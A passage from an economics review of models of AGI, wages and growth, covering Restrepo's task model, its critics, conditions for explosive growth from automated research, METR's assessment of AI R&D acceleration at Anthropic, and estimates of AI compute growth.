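A group's wages can still fall for a time. When compute first becomes able to do one of the group's tasks, the people still doing that task earn what the compute would cost, so their pay falls as compute gets cheaper. Their pay recovers once they have all moved to tasks that take more compute. This assumes that extra work of one kind makes the other kinds more valuable, as it does in the example.

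Such a transition could take a long time. In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite a study's estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people will remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

Now suppose that the economy has 3,600 units of compute from the beginning and has to wait for the algorithms.

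| Algorithms available | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Task 1 only | 600 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Both tasks | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |

The first breakthrough multiplies the wage by six, because the economy suddenly has a great deal of task 1 and only people can do task 2. The second breakthrough immediately raises output by two-thirds and cuts the wage by two-thirds. Restrepo shows that in this kind of transition, a group's wage always falls this way when computers become able to do the last of its tasks.

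Lichtenberg sees a resemblance between the model and the building trades in 2026. Construction workers on American data centres earned about $81,800 on average, 32 per cent more than those on other projects, and some electricians made $260,000. The comparison is reasonable, since data centres need a lot of work that only people can do. But the higher pay is weak evidence for the model, because an ordinary construction boom would also raise electricians' wages.

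### Do total wages rise or collapse?

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the arrival of AGI cuts wages by 64 per cent. Both results can hold because they have different starting points.

Restrepo compares the end of the process with an economy that has no automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage in such an economy is A, the level of technology. It rises to a peak as machines take over some tasks, and returns to A when machines can do everything. Their simulations begin partway through, when the wage is already well above A. The collapse only takes it back to what workers would have earned without automation, which is consistent with Restrepo's result. Wages in his own model can also rise and then fall, as in the example, where they go from 0.5 to 3 and back down to 1.

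The two models differ in whether workers gain over the whole period. In Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of capital replaces one worker in any task that machines can do, so workers gain nothing by specialising. In Restrepo's model, workers can gain by moving to the work that takes the most compute.

Comparing wages with those in an economy without automation is little comfort to people working now. Machines already do most tasks by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, so today's wages may include some of the premium that full automation would remove. Thompson and colleagues, who make this objection, cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive their marginal product.

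According to Restrepo, if compute limits automation from now on, total wages will never fall, whatever today's starting point. Wages may fall if the limit is algorithms instead. He treats these cases as extremes, thinks the actual path could mix them, and does not say which is closer to the truth.

### The no-AGI zone when land is scarce

The proof that workers as a group cannot lose relies on their option to produce without AGI. Suppose that 10 of the 100 workers set up a separate zone and make 5 units of output, working as they did before AGI. The rest of the economy loses their marginal product, which is ten times the wage. Competitive markets already arrange work to maximise output, so the move cannot increase total output. Ten wages must therefore add up to at least 5 units, or 0.5 each.

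This argument fails once land is included, because people in the zone need land and the AGI economy will outbid them for it. Suppose the supply of land is fixed and land has a weight of 10 per cent in output, the same as Korinek and Suh gave to minerals. As compute grows, there is less land for each unit of work, and the wage falls from its peak. In the two-task economy, the wage drops below its pre-AGI level once output has grown 512-fold. With a weight of 30 per cent, which Hansen and Prescott gave to land in farming, this happens once output has grown fivefold. Land could therefore make workers poorer than before AGI early in the transition if its weight is large, but would take a very long time to do so if its weight is modest.

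Restrepo replies that wages and rents *together* would still rise. People could take their land into the zone as well, so labour and land combined must earn at least what they did before, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of society as a whole, but not of somebody who rents. In the 10 per cent case, rents are 512 times their old level by the time wages have fallen back to theirs. A worker who owns an average share of the land is then rich, while one who owns none is no better off than before AGI and will soon be poorer as wages keep falling.

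Thompson and colleagues cite the same problem in objecting to the assumption of constant returns to scale. If output also depends on rare earth minerals, doubling only labour and compute will not double output. They conclude that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour for Restrepo's results to hold. His model does not include the growth in land and energy that he expects AGI to bring.

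### When computers also do the research

So far, the economy has grown only by adding compute. Restrepo also considers an economy in which research improves technology, Z, and technology multiplies output. The growth rate of technology is

Z^(−β) · (research work)

where a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, an economy with twice the technology needs four times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. Economists call growth of this kind semi-endogenous. When only people can do research, technology can keep growing in the long run only if the number of researchers does, which ultimately requires a growing population.

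If computers can do all the research, compute takes the place of population. Suppose that a constant fraction of it goes to science and that the total grows at rate g_Q. Technology then grows at g_Q/β, and output grows at

g_Y = g_Q · (1 + 1/β).

If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β = 2, technology grows by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent, even if the population is shrinking. Using more compute in production adds 20 percentage points to output growth, and better technology adds the other 10 by making each unit of compute more productive.

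In the version with research, a production worker's wage is Z · A · CEU, which rises as fast as technology does. This is a better outlook for wages than Restrepo's discussion suggests. He writes that wages become decoupled from output and that supplementary work offers no prospect of rising pay. In the numerical example, wages grow by 10 per cent a year for ever, but output grows by 30 per cent, so labour's share still falls towards zero.

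Restrepo also calculates how much compute should go to science. With the figures above and Korinek and Suh's values for how people weigh the future (ρ = 4 per cent and η = 2), the best long-run share is about 16 per cent. The share should start higher if scientific knowledge lags behind the compute available for research, because early discoveries make all later production more productive.

In Restrepo's model, growth never explodes, however much research computers do, because the growth rate of output depends on the growth rate of compute, which is set outside the model. Korinek and Suh get infinite output in finite time because, in their model, extra output goes into building more machines, which do more research.

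### What if people keep one essential task?

The results above require α to be finite for every bottleneck. If computers could never do task 2, output in the example would be 10√Q. Labour would receive half of it for ever, and wages would grow half as fast as compute. A single essential task that computers can never do is enough to overturn the conclusion about the labour share, and critics have proposed several candidates.

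Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, proposes physical work as a bottleneck. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Restrepo's α already varies from task to task, so the model allows for this, although Bara describes it as a model in which all tasks take the same amount of computation to automate. Bara's model differs because it makes α infinite for some physical bottlenecks or, in another version, stops compute from growing. The labour share then stays positive, as in the example.

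The mathematics of the infinite case is sound, but Bara's numerical illustration gives no reason to believe the assumption. It sets the cost of an hour of physical work at 10^21 operations, which is finite, and finds that computers start to do such work after 92 years. Several of the inputs are wrong or unrealistic:

- The illustration starts with 10^22 operations per *year*, although Bara's introduction gives that number as the world's AI compute per *second*. With the units corrected, the wait is 6 years.
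- The workforce is only about 500,000 people. With 3 billion, the wait goes back up to 49 years.
- Compute grows by 22 per cent a year. If it doubled every year instead, 3 billion workers would have 14 years.
- The labour share is zero in year 100. With Bara's own inputs, Restrepo's formula gives 17 per cent.

High costs can therefore delay the automation of physical work by anything from a few years to several decades, but they prevent it only if compute stops growing. Robots also need motors, joints and hands, which Restrepo's bundle of compute and energy leaves out. A shortage of these parts might be a better reason to doubt that physical work will be automated, but it would also be temporary, because factories can make more of them.

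Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the lasting bottleneck is checking what AI has done. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute grows, with the cost of verifying the result. Verification costs more when experts are expensive and when errors take a long time to show, as with a bad investment that can look fine for years. In their model, AI work adds to output only if people can afford to check it. Firms have reasons to deploy unchecked work anyway, and that work uses up resources and does hidden damage. They write that humans "will indeed be missed", in a direct reply to Restrepo.

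Their conclusion comes partly from their production function, which multiplies the work that nobody can measure, and that only people do, by all other work. This makes human judgement essential by assumption. On Restrepo's first premise, computers could do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker is likely to share the blind spots of the AI it checks and so miss the same errors. This is a good reason not to rely on such checks now, but human judgement would be a permanent bottleneck only if no amount of compute could ever produce a reliable checker. Catalini and colleagues also expect machines to keep taking over work that now needs human judgement.

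The argument is stronger for the transition. People learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs reduces the later supply of experts just as the amount of work to check is growing. Verification could then limit output for a long time, and experienced checkers could earn a great deal, even if computers eventually replaced them.

The third candidate is work that people value because a person does it, and Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example. Restrepo's argument about the therapist does not help much here, because no amount of compute turns a machine's run into a human achievement. They point out, however, that Restrepo's growth result does not require machines to replace athletes, only to do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. If there is a limit to what people will pay for an extra hour of sport, athletes are in the same position as the musicians in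 the earlier example, and labour's share still goes to zero.

The economist Alex Imas doubts that there is such a limit. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of what the customer is buying. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that this is because people are naturally scarce. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes some of his experimental evidence. Participants would pay about twice as much for the same good after learning that some people, chosen at random, could not buy it. This premium shrank sharply when AI had helped to make the good. These experiments suggest that people pay for exclusivity and think of AI products as easy to copy. They do not show whether people would keep spending the same *share* of their income on human services as they became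 a hundred times richer.

Thompson and colleagues offer evidence closer to that question. As incomes rise, people spend a growing share on healthcare, education and entertainment. Restrepo's production function combines technology with consumers' tastes, so its constant returns imply instead that richer people want the same mix of things in larger amounts. The shift in spending supports Imas only in part, because a patient may want a cure more than a human doctor, and computers could provide much of what people now buy from these industries.

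Even a small lasting demand for human work would raise wages a great deal. Suppose people always spent 5 per cent of their income on services that only humans can provide. At an output of 10,000, workers in those services would share 500 units, compared with the 100 that all workers earn in the last row of the first table. At an output of a million, they would share 50,000, while workers in the original example would still share 100.

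## When does automating research make growth explosive?

Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising. Whether automating research has this effect depends partly on whether extra output is invested in more machines, as it is in Korinek and Suh's model but not in Restrepo's.

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two ways in which AI could cause explosive growth. Machines could do all the work of making more machines, or they could do the research that makes machines better. An economy could have either without the other. For example, software might do the research while people ran the mines and factories.

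### Machines that reproduce themselves

If machines can do all production work, output is

Y = A·K + B·L

where A is what one machine produces in a year and B is what one worker produces. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. With A = 0.5, an economy that invests 40 per cent of its output adds at least a fifth to its stock of machines each year, before wear and tear.

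Better technology then raises the growth rate. If A improves by 2 per cent a year, growth rises from 20 per cent to 24 per cent after ten years and 54 per cent after fifty. People might save less as they got richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, saving would not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Natural resources would slow this down. Suppose they have a fixed weight of 5 per cent in output, slightly more than their current share of income. By the task model's formula, g/(1 − α), technology that improves by 1 per cent a year makes output grow by 1.5 per cent a year when machines have a weight of a third, and by 20 per cent when they have the remaining 95 per cent. Growth would then settle at a constant rate about 13 times as high as before.

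Even without better technology or cheaper hardware, growth could be very fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a different definition of explosive growth, a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, and calculates how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to reach that rate. If the economy saves a fifth of its output, the worker would have to cost about $15,000 or less. Enough hardware to match a human brain cost roughly that much in 2023, if the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and counts only compute and electricity, not the robot bodies that physical work would require.

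Self-reproducing machines could arrive even if they stayed expensive, because rising wages would eventually make them worth building. Suppose that a machine able to replace one worker in every task always costs $10 million, and that ordinary equipment has a weight of a third in production. In Trammell and Korinek's model, firms start building such machines once the economy has $5 million of equipment per worker. The United States has about $420,000 per worker, which would take about 125 years to reach $5 million if it grew by 2 per cent a year.

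The effect on wages depends on whether the economy gets more machines or better ones. As the earlier examples showed, more machines cannot lower the wage when there are only two inputs and constant returns to scale, but better machines can. Suppose that some capital works alone, as robots, and the rest is equipment for human workers, which again has a weight of a third in what they make. When robots become more productive, owners move capital away from human workplaces until both uses earn the same return. If robots become four times as productive, the wage halves, unless the technology that people work with improves enough to make up for it. Trammell and Korinek call this labour-depleting technology.

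### Machines that improve themselves

The usual research equation in semi-endogenous models has one more exponent than Restrepo's:

growth rate of A = δ · A^(−β) · R^λ

where A is technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The extra exponent, λ, measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. As before, a positive β means that ideas get harder to find.

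The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If research effort keeps growing by 3 per cent a year and r is one third, technology eventually grows by 1 per cent a year.

Now let machines do all the research, while production still needs people. Output is roughly proportional to A·L, and the stock of machines grows in line with output. Each time technology doubles, the economy has twice as many machines to do research with. Putting A·L in place of R gives

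growth rate of A = δ · A^(λ−β) · L^λ

The feedback from better technology to more research outweighs diminishing returns if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 19 per cent, so growth is explosive. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, each doubling halves the growth rate, because the extra research does not offset the greater difficulty of finding ideas.

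Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that r is about one third for the American economy as a whole. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth unless the population grew. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

The economy might still grow quickly for a long time before it settled at that rate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months, so research effort could multiply several times before the supply of workers to build more chips limited it. Progress during those years might also be enough to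 automate production, after which growth would no longer depend on r being above 1.

r may also be higher for machines than for people. Bloom and colleagues' estimate reflects a research workforce whose average ability probably fell as it grew. Correcting for ability, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu put r at about 0.6. Copies of the best AI model would all be equally good, so their average ability wouldn't fall as their number grew. Machines can also exchange results faster than people, and one large system may be able to combine more ideas than many small ones.

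Returns also differ greatly between fields. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast, which gives an r of about 5. This estimate is too high if advances in other industries helped chip designers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI software research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9.

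| Field of research | Return to research, r | Explosive if machines do all the research in it? |
|---|---|---|
| American economy as a whole | About 0.33 | No |
| The same, corrected for researchers' ability | About 0.6 | No |
| AI software | 1.2 to 1.9 | Yes |
| Semiconductors | About 5 | Yes |

The last column applies only if better technology in a field increases research effort in the same proportion and no other input limits that effort.

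Under two other theories of innovation, automating research would accelerate growth much less, or not at all. In one, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so progress can only approach a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. In the other, companies innovate for the profit they can make before a rival overtakes them. If progress became very fast, each innovation would earn money for so short a time that companies would stop investing in research. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which automating part of the research process lowers growth for this reason.

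If machines took over only research, workers would do much better than they would with self-reproducing machines. Production would still require workers, so their wages would rise with technology and they would keep a positive share of income.

### What a singularity means in a growth model

In a growth model, a singularity is a date at which the formula gives infinite output. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish this from growth that accelerates for ever but leaves output finite at every date. The table compares both with steady growth. All three cases start at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

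| Year | Output if growth stays at 10% | Output if the growth rate itself rises by 5% a year | Output if the growth rate rises in proportion to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 | Infinite |

In the last column, output takes five years to double the first time and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so output doubles infinitely many times within ten years.

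Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that a singularity doesn't require machines to do everything. Suppose that machines have a weight of α in production and do a share s of research, and that σ is 1 in both. Output grows without limit in finite time if

s · r / (1 − α) > 1

As in the task model, the division by 1 − α comes from investment, but here the extra machines from that investment also do more research. Korinek and Suh's condition for infinite output is the same inequality in different notation.

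| What machines do | Is there a singularity? | With r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| All production, but technology improves at a fixed rate | No, though growth keeps accelerating | No |
| All research and a third of production | If r is above 0.67 | No |
| Half of research and 80% of production | If r is above 0.4 | No |
| All research and 80% of production | If r is above 0.2 | Yes |
| All production and any fixed share of research | Always | Yes |

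The two kinds of automation therefore reinforce each other. Automated production makes an explosion possible even when returns to research are poor. Erdil and Besiroglu took r to be 0.32 and concluded that growth explodes if the weight of reproducible inputs in production is above 0.68. They considered this a fairly strong argument but put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They were unsure about regulation, the pace of automation, and how quickly the economy could obtain land, energy and capital.

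Some historical evidence supports the mechanism. Michael Kremer explained the acceleration of world population growth over a million years by a similar feedback, in which more people had more ideas and better technology fed more people. The feedback ended when families stopped having more children as they got richer. On this account, AI would restart it, with machines in place of people. However, Kremer's test relies on population figures for the distant past, and Guinnane's objections to such figures apply even more strongly to that period than to the year 1500.

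Nothing in a real economy becomes infinite, so some assumption of the model must fail before the date it gives for a singularity. Ideas might run out, in which case β would rise until progress stopped. Experiments and construction take time. The economy might also run short of resources that it cannot replace. Trammell and Korinek show that a fixed resource with a constant weight of 5 per cent would hardly matter, because s·r would then only have to exceed 0.05 to meet the condition. If resources are complements to everything else, output eventually depends on how fast people or machines find ways to use them more efficiently. Growth then eventually slows if r is below 1, even with production and research fully automated. But the slowdown would begin only after resources took a much larger share of income, so a long period of accelerating growth could come first.

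### Feedback between research sectors

Research on chips and AI software, which makes virtual researchers cheaper, has much higher returns than other research, a difference that a single r for the whole economy leaves out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological feedback loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic feedback loop, progress raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the diminishing returns to ideas.

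Three sectors are enough to illustrate the condition, though the paper allows for more general links between sectors. Software research makes AI software more efficient, hardware research increases the computing a dollar buys, and research in the rest of the economy raises output and so increases spending on computing. All three increase the number of virtual researchers. Suppose machines do a share s of the research in each sector, again with σ = 1, and every sector uses the same virtual researchers.

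If the number of virtual researchers rises by 1 per cent, software efficiency eventually rises by s·r per cent, using the values of s and r for software. The same holds for hardware. Spending rises by s·r/(1 − α) per cent, because of investment. The three effects multiply the number of virtual researchers, so their percentages add up. The feedback is explosive if

(s·r for software) + (s·r for hardware) + (s·r for other research)/(1 − α) > 1

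since each round then produces a larger percentage increase than the last.

Let r for software be 0.8, somewhat below the estimates above, and let α be a third. If machines do all software research and nothing else, the sum is 0.8 and the feedback dies out. If they also do 5 per cent of the research in the other two sectors, hardware adds 0.25 and other research adds 0.025, which raises the sum to 1.075 and makes growth explosive.

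Growth is explosive in this example only because hardware's r is so high. If spillovers from other industries mean that its true value is 3 rather than 5, the sum falls to 0.975 and there is no explosion. The economic loop matters much less at this stage, because machines do so little of the research that raises output elsewhere.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They assume this amount of automation rather than predict it, so the result suggests how fast the feedback would work, not when a singularity will happen.

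When σ is below 1, automating a fixed 5 per cent of tasks would not be enough for an explosion, because the tasks left to people eventually limit each sector's research. With σ = 0.5, unlimited machine work on those 5 per cent could never raise a sector's research output by more than 11 per cent. Progress would speed up once and then depend on people again. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if the automated share of tasks keeps rising fast enough.

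### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. Better software can multiply the number of virtual researchers within months without adding any of the chips they need for experiments. So whether better software alone could cause an explosion depends on how well research labour substitutes for compute. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, an unlimited number of researchers would at most double research output, just as unlimited machines only doubled the output of 100 workers.

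Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for leading AI companies. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so an explosion without more chips is plausible. The second model assumes that the experiments that matter must grow with the largest AI models. Its estimate of σ is about 0, which means that adding researchers helps little without a proportional increase in compute.

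The results differ so much because they depend on what counts as an experiment. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, a company with ten times as much compute can test many more ideas. If they need a model of the latest size, and that size has also grown tenfold, the company can run no more tests than before. Whitfill and Wu could not tell which description was right from their limited data on wages and research compute alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also leaves the question open.

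Researchers often learn useful things from tests on small models, so σ is probably not 0 for all AI research. But some improvements appear only at full scale, and a company that has already run the useful small tests may find that σ is much lower than its past experience suggested.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies a different possible obstacle. Most models of automated research assume that enough weak researchers could do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore uses a task model of research and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

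Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI becomes able to do every task but gets no more efficient, the company has the equivalent of at most 1,100 researchers. If AI becomes extremely efficient but can do only half the tasks, the other half still limits research. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, that limit is the equivalent of about 590 researchers. Research accelerates without limit only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

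Each of them has its own return to research, and both returns must be above 1.

| | Central estimate of the return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49 per cent of simulations that draw values from these ranges. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Growth explodes in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

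The capability estimate is based on how long tasks take a skilled person. The length of the software and research tasks that leading models complete in half of attempts has doubled every four to seven months. To convert this length into the share of all research tasks that models can do, Tadepalli assumes that task difficulty has a Pareto tail. Korinek and Suh made the same assumption, but measured difficulty by compute rather than human time. Neither assumption rests on strong evidence about the hardest tasks, which matter most in the long run.

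The model leaves out compute for experiments and for training, so the 49 per cent is not a probability for the real world. Including this compute would make an explosion less likely. The model also holds the stock of chips fixed, and AI progress could accelerate more easily if the stock kept growing.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)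 gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to METR. The team tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. They saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, so the whole industry may not have sped up as much as Anthropic has. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

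Outsiders cannot check the most important steps because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the current acceleration. Many of the redacted findings also had several plausible interpretations. METR's access still makes its judgement more valuable than the company's own statements. METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

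Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what doubling the pace of AI progress implies for research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research in turn needs labour and compute for experiments. If these have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, tripling the pace of software research without extra compute for experiments takes nine times as much labour.

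Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for faster progress using up easy ideas sooner. Cotra notes that this is similar to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees report informally. The similarity is weak support, since people are poor at judging their own productivity and the calculation depends on the assumed σ.

METR's Thomas Kwa bases a more cautious calculation on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research may have grown less than code, because researchers also choose questions and interpret results. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Code written by AI might well be longer than necessary, which would make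 the gain smaller.

METR's result also bears on the dispute about compute. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights, no number of virtual researchers could triple the pace of software research. A true doubling of AI progress caused mainly by faster researchers would require such a tripling, so it would suggest that σ is higher, or that researchers were much scarcer than compute to begin with. The estimate of 1.4 is consistent even with σ = 0.5, because it would require software to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which nine times as much labour could achieve. METR's figures are moderate evidence against a severe shortage of compute for experiments so far, but weak evidence about what would happen if labour grew another hundredfold.

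They don't show that growth has become self-sustaining, either. A speed-up from 1 to 2 could be a single gain from new tools or the start of a continuing acceleration. In the research equation, a single increase in research effort raises the pace of progress for a while, until diminishing returns lower it again. The feedback is explosive only if the extra progress leads to enough additional research to make the next year's gain larger. METR's assessment covers about one year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish these cases.

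### From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Doubling the speed of AI research halves the time models take to reach a given ability, but it doesn't double the speed of economic growth. In the three-sector example, software research increases the number of virtual researchers, but output rises only when machines do more production or when research elsewhere gives people better technology. People also have to adopt the models, and weak links in production limit how much the models add to output.

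Trammell and Korinek expect an explosion that starts in software to give little warning in ordinary economic statistics. AI companies are a small part of the economy, and their research could accelerate enormously before it changed GDP noticeably. GDP could therefore grow slowly for years even if such an explosion had begun, so these statistics cannot rule it out. Better tests would use evidence from inside the companies, such as whether the speed-up in their research keeps growing while their compute doesn't.

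Progress in software might also require new information that only the wider economy can supply, from places such as factories, hospitals and offices. People learn much of what they know by doing their jobs, and AI models have so far relied on the vast record of human work on the internet. If progress does require such new information, virtual researchers will eventually have to wait for it. Research could then grow no faster than the economy that supplies the information, and the high returns measured for software would no longer be enough to make growth explosive.

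A software explosion would also have to end if, as Restrepo assumes, the compute needed for each task settles at a final value. From then on, more AI work would require more computers.

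## How fast can computation grow, and what could hold it back?

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without bound, though most of his results only require it to become very large. Computers can do more work if people buy more chips, if engineers design better ones, or if researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same task. In his notation, more and better chips raise Q, while better algorithms lower α.

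### The stock of AI compute

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's weight as its maximum number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second, so the total is about 4 × 10^22 per second.

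The world's stock of AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months*, but growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock cannot grow faster than these additions for long, so if this continues, it will soon take nine months to double.

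Most of the increase has come from more hardware. OpenAI's computers used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while their capacity rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Power use therefore rose 9.5-fold and compute per watt only 1.7-fold. At OpenAI's latest ratio, the world's stock of AI chips would need about 23 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* similarly estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state.

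### Measuring the AI economy

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate what American AI computers produce. They imagine moving every data centre and AI research lab to an island. The island imports electricity, labour and chips, and exports AI services to the human economy. Training a new model counts as investment, because the model improves later services. The island's GDP is the value of its services and training, minus the electricity and labour it imports. Chips add to the island's capital but don't change its GDP, because they count as both investment and imports, which cancel.

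Few companies publish how much compute they run, so Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of electricity use. They convert electricity into hours of chip time, using each chip's power rating and its share of the chip stock, and multiply the hours by rental prices. They assume that companies split compute equally between training and serving customers, and that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of the compute used to provide them.

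| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Compute (million H100-equivalents) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Cost of electricity | $2.3 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.9 billion |
| AI GDP at current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP adjusted for quality (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

The last row is so much larger because AI services improved while their prices fell. For each level of performance, Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per unit of text fell 35-fold a year, but answers got 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell about 16-fold a year.

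At 2023 prices, the island's output in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces. But people use that much AI only because it has become cheaper, and many of the extra uses are worth little. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not mean equally large economic gains. They calculate that even if all the quality gains passed into final output, American growth would have been at most 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Their figures for spending and physical compute are more useful for testing Restrepo's premise, because they don't depend on how much a better answer is worth.

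### More chips, better chips and better algorithms

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending rose 5.9-fold and compute 9.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, so each dollar bought about 1.65 times as much compute. The table shows these increases as yearly rates and includes estimates for algorithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.4-fold | Korinek and McKelvey |
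| Compute per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.3-fold | Korinek and McKelvey |
| Hardware efficiency, 2014–2023 | 1.5-fold | Thompson and colleagues |
| Algorithms for language models, 2014–2023 | 3-fold | Thompson and colleagues |

Thompson and colleagues doubt that chips can keep improving. Microprocessor performance rose by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. Gains in performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent a year to 8 per cent between the mid-1990s and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but circuits are approaching the size of atoms, and manufacturers will find it increasingly hard to shrink them.

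These figures cover general-purpose processors, and none extends past 2018. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that hardware efficiency for language models improved 45-fold between 2014 and 2023. That is about 53 per cent a year, as fast as microprocessors improved in the 1990s. Improvement in AI hardware had not visibly slowed by 2023, though the atomic limit still applies.

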